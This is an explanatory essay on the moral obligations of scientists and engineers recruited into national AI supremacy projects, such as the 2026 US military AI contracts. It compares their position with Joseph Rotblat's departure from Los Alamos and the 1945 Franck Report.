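# Obligations of scientists and engineers recruited into national AI supremacy projects

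## What recruited researchers are asked to do and how they can respond

A national AI supremacy project is a government's effort to gain and keep a lead over rival states in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether it runs the work itself or has companies do it. These projects depend on people with rare technical skills. Governments recruit them by offering a post or a grant, or by signing a contract with their employer. Physicists debated what such recruits owe, and to whom, during the atomic bomb projects of the 1940s, and the military AI contracts of 2026 have revived the debate.

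Suppose an engineer joined a company in California to train language models for a commercial product. Her employer then signs an agreement with the US Department of Defense, and her manager asks her to help adapt the model for a classified network. She will not learn what most of its users do with it. She believes a rival state is building the same thing, and she knows a colleague could take over her part within a month. Does she owe her country this work? What does she owe her colleagues, and the people abroad the military may use the model against? Must she refuse, speak out or leave, or may she stay?

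### The projects at the end of 2026

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which called for a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. He directed the Department of Energy to join federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI agents into one research platform, with national laboratories, companies and universities taking part. In the department's announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the nation's "brightest minds" had answered the call before and the United States was calling on them again. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects chosen from over 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

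Much of this is civilian science, in fields that Trump's order lists, such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. But the order also includes national security among the mission's aims and calls for strict vetting of users. In January 2026 the Pentagon's leadership announced that it would support the platform and use it for weapons developers and troops. A biologist who joins without thinking about war may therefore build tools that serve both civilian and military purposes.

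Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, writing that it would coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). He has told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). The force is led by the director of national intelligence, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the government's personnel director. When it was announced, it had no statutory authority, budget or place in government (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). On that footing it cannot employ anyone, including researchers, or give a company orders. Its leaders do have such powers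 through the offices they already hold, and one of them was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic at the time of the announcement.

The most concrete requests come from the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from "warfighting" and automated decision-making to logistics and intelligence. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes these terms using more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher whom Biddle interviewed, was struck by terms under which engineers work "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. Many of the papers are heavily redacted,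 so they show the kind of work better than its details. The Pentagon also reportedly asked OpenAI for a system that refuses fewer requests (Udinmwen, 2026, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*). An engineer's part in that can look small, perhaps a few weeks spent retraining a model on new examples of when to refuse.

In the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race, told officials to get new models to troops within 30 days of public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend.) He also ordered special pay and hiring powers to bring in technical staff. By June the Pentagon was also recruiting young people for two-year terms in a "War Force", as Tucker (2026)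 reported in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*.

The instruction in the same memorandum that matters most to engineers at the companies gave Hegseth's department 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. An all-lawful-use clause lets a government use an AI model for any purpose it considers lawful, without limits set by the supplier. Defense One (2026) explained that, in practice, a use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard that governs military force in general.

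Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has defended the clause on the grounds that no single private company should control the rules of the US military (quoted in Toh and Mullins 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Courts and voters can check a government, but they have no comparable control over a software supplier's usage policy. The main objection is that the law rules out less than people suppose. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a 6 July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. Michael's argument is still a good reason for a company to hesitate before vetoing lawful policy. It gives an engineer much less reassurance, because it concerns who will decide and doesn't show that they will decide well.

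In February the administration blacklisted Anthropic from federal contracting after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's lawsuits have since brought one ruling for the company, described in Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), and one for the Pentagon, covered in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. On 1 May the department announced agreements with other suppliers to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. Some reports give seven because Oracle was added later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Two months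 later, Senator Warren was still asking for the text of the agreements and any safeguards in them, so most of the engineers doing the work have probably not read the terms either.

China's government steers AI work at least as directly. In 2017 its State Council, or cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and other firms to lead national platforms in particular fields. Under a policy of military–civil fusion, the Communist Party also wants civilian research to serve the armed forces. A 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. An engineer in Hangzhou can ask the same questions as the one in California but has fewer safe ways to act on the answers.

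### The responses open to a researcher

A researcher can accept the post or task on the employer's terms. A common reason is the rival-threat justification, the argument that taking part is right because a dangerous rival would otherwise get the technology first. Some also join because they think citizens owe their government their skills, or because they like the work or the pay.

A researcher who joins with conditions accepts only part of the work, or accepts all of it for as long as some fact holds. The Californian engineer might offer to work on logistics but not targeting. Her employer can agree to limit her own assignments this way. But once it has signed an all-lawful-use clause, it cannot promise that the military will keep her model out of targeting, because it has given up control over that use.

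Internal dissent means objecting through memos, petitions or meetings while staying in the project. The objector remains close to the decisions, which helps only if someone there is willing to listen. In his memorandum, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. An engineer who asks for slower testing is arguing against stated policy, so even a well-written memo may have little effect.

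Conscientious refusal is declining to do particular work because one judges it wrong, whether by turning down a post, refusing a task or resigning. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project on these grounds in 1944, and some Google employees have resigned over military AI contracts. Turning down a post usually requires less sacrifice than refusing from inside a project, but someone already inside knows what the work is.

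Whistleblowing goes further than refusing to work, because it means disclosing wrongdoing or danger, without the employer's permission, to someone who might act on it. If the information is classified, disclosing it can be a crime even when the danger is real.

A researcher can also work with scientists abroad. Those who do so on principle often believe that a scientist's first allegiance is to humanity or the world scientific community rather than to one state, a view called internationalist loyalty. Joint papers and shared safety standards are ordinary, lawful forms of this cooperation. Trump's Genesis order even requires officials to look for international collaborations where appropriate, though outside partners must obey classification and export-control rules. The most extreme form of cooperation, passing secrets to another government, is espionage whatever the motive.

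One person may go through several of these in turn, joining on conditions, objecting when the conditions fail, and then resigning. Whether she ought to depends largely on how one understands four ideas:

- Complicity is sharing in responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, by knowingly contributing to it. Philosophers dispute how much the contributor has to know and how close the contribution has to be, and an engineer who improves a general model for a customer with secret uses is a hard case on both counts.
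- The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which very many people each contributed a little. An air strike that officers plan with a language model rests on the work of thousands of engineers, data workers and analysts, and hardly any of them knew of the target.
- The replaceability argument is the claim that refusing is pointless because someone else will do the same work. Toh and Mullins report evidence on both sides: Palantir quickly took over when Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for AI targeting and intelligence, but eight months after the break with Anthropic it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate substitute.
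- Demandingness is how much a moral duty may require a person to sacrifice before it stops binding them. Giving up one well-paid job while other companies are hiring is a modest sacrifice, and losing a visa or going to prison is a heavy one.

### Permission, duty and blame

People who disagree about the Californian engineer are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether she is morally permitted to refuse, others whether she is morally required to, and others whether anyone could fairly blame her if she wrongly went along.

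American law does not conscript AI researchers, so a recruited researcher is legally free to turn the work down. Someone who takes the rival-threat justification seriously could still object on moral grounds that if losing the race would be a disaster and she is one of the few people who can prevent it, refusing looks like a doctor leaving during an epidemic. This argument applies only if she is hard to replace. Recruiters who tell her both that the country cannot do without her and that someone else will do the job if she won't are contradicting themselves. Her refusal is pointless only to the extent that she is replaceable, and to that extent it also does little harm to the national effort.

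A recruited researcher who may refuse the work does not necessarily have a duty to refuse it. She has that duty only if the work is wrong or too likely to contribute to a wrong, her share amounts to complicity, and refusing would not require more sacrifice than morality can demand. How much it matters that someone else could replace her depends on one's moral theory. If only outcomes matter and a colleague would do exactly the same work, her refusal changes nothing and she has no duty to refuse, but if taking part in a wrong is itself wrong, the colleague's willingness is irrelevant. The evidence from Google and Anthropic does not settle her case because it concerns whole companies, and a company with a leading model is much harder to replace than most of the people who work on it.

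A recruited engineer's blame depends on what she knew, what pressure she was under and how large her part was. Secrecy gives her a real excuse for particular operations she was not told about. It is a weaker excuse for not knowing the general purpose of the work than it was before 2026. In a public memorandum, Hegseth announced AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). An engineer at one of the eight companies can say that she did not know about a given strike, but it would be odd for her to say that she had no idea what sort of customer her company was serving.

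Confusing the three questions does harm in two ways. When someone praises a researcher for resigning, meaning only that she had every right to go, colleagues who stay may hear an accusation. And people may take "nobody could blame him for staying" as proof that he was right to stay, when a person can do wrong under so much pressure, or in such ignorance, that blame would be unfair.

### Where the atomic bomb comparison holds and where it fails

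Trump and Wright invoke the Manhattan Project to recruit scientists, and critics use it to warn them. The comparison is partly sound. Many physicists joined in the 1940s because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first, without knowing how far Germany had got. Western and Chinese AI researchers know just as little about the most secret work on the other side. In both periods the state needed a small number of experts and told many of them little about the overall project. Those experts could see dangers earlier than the officials who employed them, which is a large part of why people think they have special obligations.

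Unlike an atomic bomb, which has one use, AI has many. A scientist could refuse to build the bomb by refusing to work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. A language model that drafts supply orders can also help an officer choose targets, and an improvement for one task often carries over to the other. A researcher who wants no part in weapons can avoid certain customers or assignments, but she would have to give up most of the field to be sure that nothing she built ever reached a weapon.

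Her employer is usually a private company, too. Private firms also worked on the Manhattan Project, but the government owned the plants and the bombs, and Toh and Mullins describe how wartime planners dictated terms to industry, including prices and wages. The military now mostly rents its AI. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven and was developed with taxpayer money. An engineer therefore has options that a Los Alamos physicist lacked. She can press her company to turn down a contract or insist on limits, or she can move to a competitor without leaving her profession. But her company also has a commercial interest in its work for the state, so an appeal to her patriotism may partly be meant to benefit its shareholders.

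Military AI has no single moment of use like the bombings of August 1945. Scientists who wanted to influence the atomic bomb's use had until then, and afterwards everyone could see what it had done. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's AI platform in its first five months, most of them presumably for office work, and new models keep arriving. An objector has no single decision to oppose, and a researcher who resolves to leave if the military misuses the model may never see an event that clearly counts as misuse. Researchers who join to counter a rival face the same difficulty. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the reason many physicists had joined the bomb project. Hegseth expects the AI race to last "for the foreseeable future", so a researcher who joins until the rival is beaten has no obvious day on which to reconsider.

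## Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos, 1944

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. He resigned in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building one. Historians usually call him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Many of his colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb, but they stayed. The case shows that a researcher's decision to stay can depend on whether they treat a rival's threat as a condition of taking part or only as a reason for starting.

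### Why Rotblat joined

Early in 1939, in Warsaw, Rotblat found that a uranium atom releases spare neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons could split more atoms, and he calculated that the chain reaction would take less than a microsecond, which meant an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, recorded in 1998, he said he had tried to put the idea out of his mind because he did not think scientists should work on weapons of mass destruction. But Germans had done much of the research that led to fission, and he could not count on German physicists to share his scruples.

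That April Rotblat moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. Over the summer he came to believe that the Allies should build the bomb so that nobody would use it. He reasoned that if Hitler had the bomb, the Allies could deter him from using it only by threatening to retaliate with their own.

He was still undecided in August, when he visited Poland and put the question to his former professor, Ludwik Wertenstein. Rotblat described their talk to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Wertenstein found nothing wrong with the calculations. He said that he would not do such work himself, but that Rotblat had to follow his own conscience. Rotblat got back to England just before Germany invaded Poland, leaving behind his wife, Tola, who was too ill to travel. Poland fell within weeks,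 and he could no longer see what would stop the German army. By November he had asked Chadwick for permission to begin.

Some physicists refused to work on the bomb despite the fear of Hitler. Marnham points out in *Shadow of the Bomb* that Max Born and Lise Meitner, two of the leading physicists of the day, would have nothing to do with it.

In 1943 Britain and the United States agreed to pool their work, on terms that required every member of the British team to be a British subject. Rotblat refused to give up his Polish citizenship because he meant to return to Poland after the war and help rebuild science there. General Leslie Groves, who was in charge of the Manhattan Project, made an exception for him, and he reached Los Alamos in early 1944.

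### Why he left

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes a "disagreeable shock" he had in March 1944. He was lodging with the Chadwicks at Los Alamos when Groves came to dinner and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the fight against Germany, and he had believed he was working to prevent a Nazi victory.

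Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, gave Rotblat another worry. Bohr often came to Rotblat's room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat told Sherwin that until then he had thought only about Germany and had never considered what the bomb would do to the world after the war.

Meanwhile Rotblat was losing his fear of a German bomb. He saw how much money, labour and industry the United States was using and how far it still was from success, and he doubted that a Germany under attack could do better. He kept working, he said in 1998, because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. Then Chadwick told him of intelligence that Germany was not working on a bomb, and within days Rotblat asked to leave.

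The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, Captain Peer de Silva, responded by showing Chadwick a thick dossier alleging that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been meeting a young woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security regulation. In an unpublished article quoted in The Independent's *Sir Joseph Rotblat*, he wrote that they had discussed his wife and his plans to return to Poland, but never the project. The dossier included dates and places, but Rotblat could prove that he had been elsewhere, and de Silva conceded that it was worthless.

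Rotblat was still forbidden to tell anyone why he was leaving. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, and his colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing his real reason. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. A box containing his research notes and letters disappeared on the train from Washington to New York, and he never got it back. His resignation withdrew his own labour from the project, but because he could not explain it, he had no chance to make his colleagues ask whether they should leave too.

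### How well the account holds up

Rotblat published none of this until 1985, and he said then that he had left out personal matters that were not necessarily unimportant. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that the British in effect pushed him out. Groves had let some French scientists join the project in Canada. After the liberation of France, they wanted to go home and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist, and Groves feared that they would reveal secrets. Chadwick could calm the quarrel by removing all non-British members of his team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

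Wellerstein dates the French quarrel to December 1944. Rotblat told Sherwin that he had heard the news about Germany in October. If he was right about the month, the quarrel cannot have prompted his request to leave, though it may help explain why Chadwick let him go after first objecting. Chadwick also had a practical reason, writing that British nuclear physics would gain from having Rotblat back in Liverpool because nobody then in England had more experience with the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 essay suggests, "but no less noble".

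October is surprisingly early, as Sherwin told Rotblat at the time, and Rotblat did not always remember months correctly. He recalled reaching Los Alamos in January 1944, but the historian Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, noted that Groves's appointment book puts Rotblat in Groves's Washington office on 25 February. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also reports that papers in his archive contradict parts of his account.

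Rotblat's memory is the only source for the dinner-table remark. He thought he might have mentioned it to one colleague at the time. In the essay, he says Groves called subduing the Soviets the real purpose of the bomb, but in the Sherwin interview he says Groves called it one purpose. If it was only one purpose, Groves had not necessarily deceived the people building the bomb to counter Germany. Brown thought the remark "not implausible". Wellerstein agrees, but finds it a little "too perfect". Norris established that Groves visited Los Alamos twice in March 1944, so the dinner could have taken place. But Rotblat stayed for about eight months afterwards, so the remark cannot have been enough to make him leave.

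Rotblat's worry about his wife, Tola, was real, though it also gave him a convenient explanation for leaving. He had heard nothing from her for years, and in March 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He had a job to return to and strong reasons to be in Europe, so leaving was probably a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for an American colleague. That affects how much credit he deserves for leaving, but not his argument about whether the work was still justified, which did not depend on his feelings about home.

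### What the Allies feared and what Germany was doing

By the end of 1942 Germany had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Its physicists went on with research but never built up an industrial programme like the American one. Rotblat later blamed mistaken calculations and faulty experiments for the German failure, in Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*, and he noted that the project had folded before the American one started in earnest. (Historians still argue about what the German physicists wanted, which is a matter for a later section.)

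The Allies, however, believed that the German project was well ahead of the Manhattan Project, according to Houghton's dissertation on American atomic intelligence. One reason American scientists expected Germany to succeed was that Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, was working for the Germans. Preston (2017), in a Columbia University thesis, explains that the error lasted because each source supplied only a fragment, and officials who feared the worst case filled the gaps by assuming that Germany was trying to build a bomb.

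Groves set up an intelligence unit, the Alsos Mission, to find out how far the Germans had got in building a bomb. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb. Norris writes that Groves accepted this around the end of that month but tried to limit the spread of the news so that the scientists would keep working. It is unclear how many of them heard it before Germany surrendered in May 1945.

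Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that Britain could have corrected the mistake much earlier. By the summer of 1942, the British knew from a Norwegian informant that the Vemork plant was sending its heavy water, a material useful in reactors, to only two addresses in Germany, a research institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. The article takes this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental, and it says that Britain did not share the information. The inference is reasonable, and the information should have made the Allies less afraid. But they would still have had reason to worry, because a small programme could grow and heavy water was not the only possible route to a bomb.

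### The threat as a condition

The rival-threat justification, as Rotblat understood it, lasts only as long as the threat does. On this argument, a scientist may take part only while

p × A > R

Here p is the probability that the rival will get the weapon in time to use it. A is the harm the project would avert if that threat is real. R is the harm the project itself risks, for example by using the weapon or starting an arms race, with each harm weighted by its likelihood.

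The numbers below are invented. They measure harm in deaths, which leaves out a good deal, such as life under Nazi rule.

| Imagined situation | p | A | p × A | R | Does the threat justify taking part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942, with little known about Germany | 20% | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 | Yes |
| Mid-1944, with the scale of the American effort plain | 5% | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | No |
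| After the news of late 1944 | 1% | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | No |

With these figures the argument fails once p drops below 10% (R divided by A), even if some threat remains. In mid-1944 Rotblat still feared a German shortcut, but the small probability given in the table is below that threshold. If R were only 50,000, the threshold would be 2.5% and he would have been right to stay until the autumn. So a scientist using this argument needs at least a rough idea of R, because it isn't enough that the rival might still succeed.

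The news about Germany lowered p. Groves's remark and Bohr's warnings gave Rotblat reasons to raise R, since a weapon aimed at the Soviet Union could start a contest that would outlast the war. Doubling R in the example would raise the threshold to 20%, and then even joining in 1942 would do no better than break even.

Rotblat's later thinking was about A. In a text published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he wrote that deterrence might have worked on a rational leader but not on Hitler, whose last order from the bunker would have been to drop the bomb on London. If so, an Allied bomb built to deter would have averted very little, and even certainty that Germany would get a bomb could not have justified building one for that purpose. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009) records that he came to regard his reasoning for joining as invalid. The Allies might have prevented a German attack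 in other ways, such as by ending the war before Germany had a bomb ready, but that was not why he had joined.

Although Rotblat was one of very many people on the project, this arithmetic still applies to his share if he advanced the project's benefits and its risks in the same proportion. Both sides of the inequality then shrink by the same factor, so the larger side stays larger. The size of his share does affect how much he should have sacrificed to withdraw it.

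The inequality does not apply to someone who thinks building such a weapon is wrong whatever the consequences. For such a person, the danger from Germany could never have justified joining.

### What a failed premise requires

Rotblat thought he should leave once the German threat had gone. He told Sherwin that fear of Germany was his only reason for working on the bomb, so without it he had nothing to weigh against his old objection to such weapons. His conclusion does not necessarily apply to a colleague who also believed that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan. Someone who loses one reason for the work has a duty to leave only if the remaining reasons are too weak to justify it.

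Someone who does dangerous work because of a threat ought to keep checking whether the threat is real, and Rotblat did some checking. When Chadwick told him of a suspicion that structures on the Channel coast were for firing radioactive material at London, Rotblat calculated that Germany could not make enough to do real damage. He was lucky to have Chadwick, who heard about intelligence before most people did. A scientist without such a friend could learn little about Germany, and asking around would have attracted the attention of the people who compiled the dossier. The duty to inquire goes only as far as a person's access, so it was much heavier for Chadwick and Groves, who had the intelligence, than for most of the scientists who relied on it.

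The duty to reconsider applied to everyone who had joined because of the danger from Germany and then learned that it had passed. They should have asked whether they would join now, for the reasons that remained. This is a better question than whether to quit, because people who have spent two years on something tend to want to finish it. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, Rotblat attributed the project's undiminished pace after Hitler's defeat largely to this kind of inertia. Reconsidering requires almost no sacrifice, so nobody could claim that the duty was too demanding. A person might reconsider honestly and still decide to stay.

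The engineer in California has no event like Germany's surrender to prompt her to reconsider, so when she joins she could decide what evidence about the rival would change her mind and set a date to look for it.

### The case for staying

Rotblat could not discuss the matter with anyone after he gave notice, but he drew on earlier and later conversations to explain why other scientists stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and planned to join the debate about using the bomb only after the first test, which took place in July 1945. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off the debate until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that the scientists in these groups had a social conscience but were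 a minority, and that the majority were content to let others decide how their work was used.

Curiosity explains why people stayed but does not justify helping to build a weapon that could destroy a city. The war with Japan is a much better reason. Germany's failure to build a bomb did nothing to end that war, and people were dying in Asia and the Pacific every month. Rotblat recalled that Japan's cruelty to prisoners of war changed many minds. A scientist who believed that the bomb would end the fighting soon, with fewer deaths than any alternative, had a reason to continue that did not depend on Germany.

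But it was a reason for a different project. Rotblat and others had agreed to build a deterrent against an enemy who might have the same weapon. The scientists did not think Japan posed that threat, so building the bomb for that war meant building it for use. That changes R a great deal, because the plan now included the deaths that deterrence might have prevented. A scientist who thought this through and accepted it is easier to defend than one who did not notice that the purpose had changed.

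Staying might also give a scientist some influence over how the government used the bomb. Rotblat gave up that chance when he left, and because he was forced to stay silent, he had no public influence either. But influence is a reason to stay only for scientists who try to use it in time. Those who planned to speak up after the test had about three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, and those who were waiting for peace would have spoken only after the bomb had been used. Some of their colleagues in Chicago tried earlier, as the next section describes.

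The fear of a later rival was better founded than the fear of Germany. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Houghton notes that American experts had thought 1953 the earliest probable date. They had overestimated Germany before they underestimated the Soviet Union, so a scientist in 1944 could not have assumed that every warning about a foreign bomb was exaggerated. Someone who expected Stalin to get the bomb anyway could reasonably have wanted the United States to have it first. The main reason for caution is Bohr's worry that the American bomb itself would drive the Soviet Union to hurry. If it did, joining the project to meet the Soviet threat also made that threat more likely, and p can't be treated as a fixed fact about the rival.

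### Blame for an honest mistake

The scientists who joined because they feared a German bomb were wrong about the threat, and their grave error helped produce the weapons that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Rotblat wrote of the false alarm that "we did not know this at the time". Few people would blame them, because Germany had first-rate physicists, its scientists had helped discover fission, and it was conquering Europe. Someone who makes a fair effort to get the best available evidence, and acts on it, can cause harm without being at fault.

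Ignorance about Germany excuses joining the project better than it excuses staying. The excuse weakened as the evidence changed, sooner for some people than for others. Rotblat had grounds for doubt from his first weeks at Los Alamos and solid news by the end of 1944. Many of his colleagues may have had no such news until Germany surrendered, and if Groves withheld it to keep them at work, he bears much of the blame for those months. After May 1945 nobody on the project could plead ignorance about Germany, and those who never reconsidered their reasons for working on it were at fault for that, even if they could have found good ones.

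Fear for a career is a weaker excuse, but it has some force. When Rotblat asked to leave in wartime, he was accused of espionage, and he escaped the charge partly because the agents had invented details that he could disprove. A colleague who foresaw that kind of trouble had reason to fear more than damage to his career. Rotblat, who later shared a Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons, was slow to condemn. He wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently if the same situation arose again.

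## The Franck Report and the Szilard petition, 1945

In June and July 1945, scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory tried to persuade the US government not to drop an atomic bomb on a Japanese city without warning. Unlike Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project six months earlier, they stayed and put their objections in writing. A committee under the physicist James Franck wrote a report, and Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, then wrote a petition. Neither document changed the decision, and the petition never reached President Harry Truman.

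### Chicago in the spring of 1945

The Chicago laboratory had built the first reactor and designed the ones that made plutonium for the bomb, and by 1945 most of that work was over. Scientists at Los Alamos were still racing to assemble the weapon. Byers (2002) reports in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* that the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked there, later admitted that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. The Chicago scientists had more time to think. Groves (1963) told an interviewer, with some irritation, that they had been free for "academic discussions". The Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, but the younger ones held seminars anyway.

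Szilard first tried to reach President Franklin Roosevelt. In March he wrote him a memorandum about the dangers of atomic bombs after the war, and Albert Einstein wrote to ask Roosevelt to meet Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April without opening Einstein's letter. Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard recalled that Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Russians easier to manage.

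Meanwhile Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up a group to advise on the bomb. According to Byers, he called it the Interim Committee because Congress did not know about it. It had a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. On 1 June the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and historians whom Byers cites think Truman decided to do so that same day. Compton told his staff about the committee on 2 June but apparently not about its advice. If so, Franck's group spent the next nine days arguing against a decision without knowing that Truman had made it.

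### The argument of the Franck Report

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) claimed no authority on national policy, but felt bound to speak because events had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" unknown to the rest of mankind. The committee thought that nuclear scientists, unlike earlier scientists, could not disclaim responsibility for how people used their discoveries, because the danger was so much greater and science could offer no defence against it.

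The Franck Report then explained why secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most. British scientists already knew most of what the Americans knew, and the French would catch up quickly. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. After the war, the project's staff would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. The United States also could not corner the world's uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and very probably had some.

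The Franck Report argued that a bigger arsenal would not bring safety either. An attacker could hide bombs in American cities and set them off together, and a rival who feared being outgunned would be more tempted to strike first. The committee expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima.

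If neither secrecy nor superiority would work, the United States had to disperse its cities and industry or reach an international agreement. An agreement required trust, and the committee doubted that anyone would trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret, used it without warning and then proposed a ban. The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations (then the name of the wartime alliance). It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

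The Franck Report is remembered for proposing a demonstration, but the committee recommended one only on the assumption that international control was possible. If it was not, they thought it might be better to postpone even a demonstration, so that other countries would enter the race late and half-heartedly. The report therefore argued against a surprise attack on either assumption, and officials who thought the hope of an agreement naive still had to answer it. Its case for delay was weaker, because delay would lengthen the American lead only if rivals had not already started, and the committee conceded that leaks might prompt them to start. Soviet spies were already inside the project, as the section after next describes.

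The Franck Report suggested two methods of international control. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for bombs, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Or countries could produce as much uranium as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound mined. Both required real inspection and some loss of sovereignty.

Nearly all of the Franck Report's argument concerns the future security of the United States. The report mentions the killing of civilians mainly as something that would horrify other nations and perhaps Americans, which may be why Szilard wanted a separate protest on moral grounds.

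### How the government's advisers responded

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note complaining that the committee had not mentioned the lives the bomb would probably save, or the warning its use would give the world. Byers calls the complaint mistaken. The committee did mention saving American lives, though only to say that other losses might outweigh it.

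The Scientific Panel answered four days later in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). The panel acknowledged that scientists disagreed, but it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. It also advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel and recommended dropping the bomb soon, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings (Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*).

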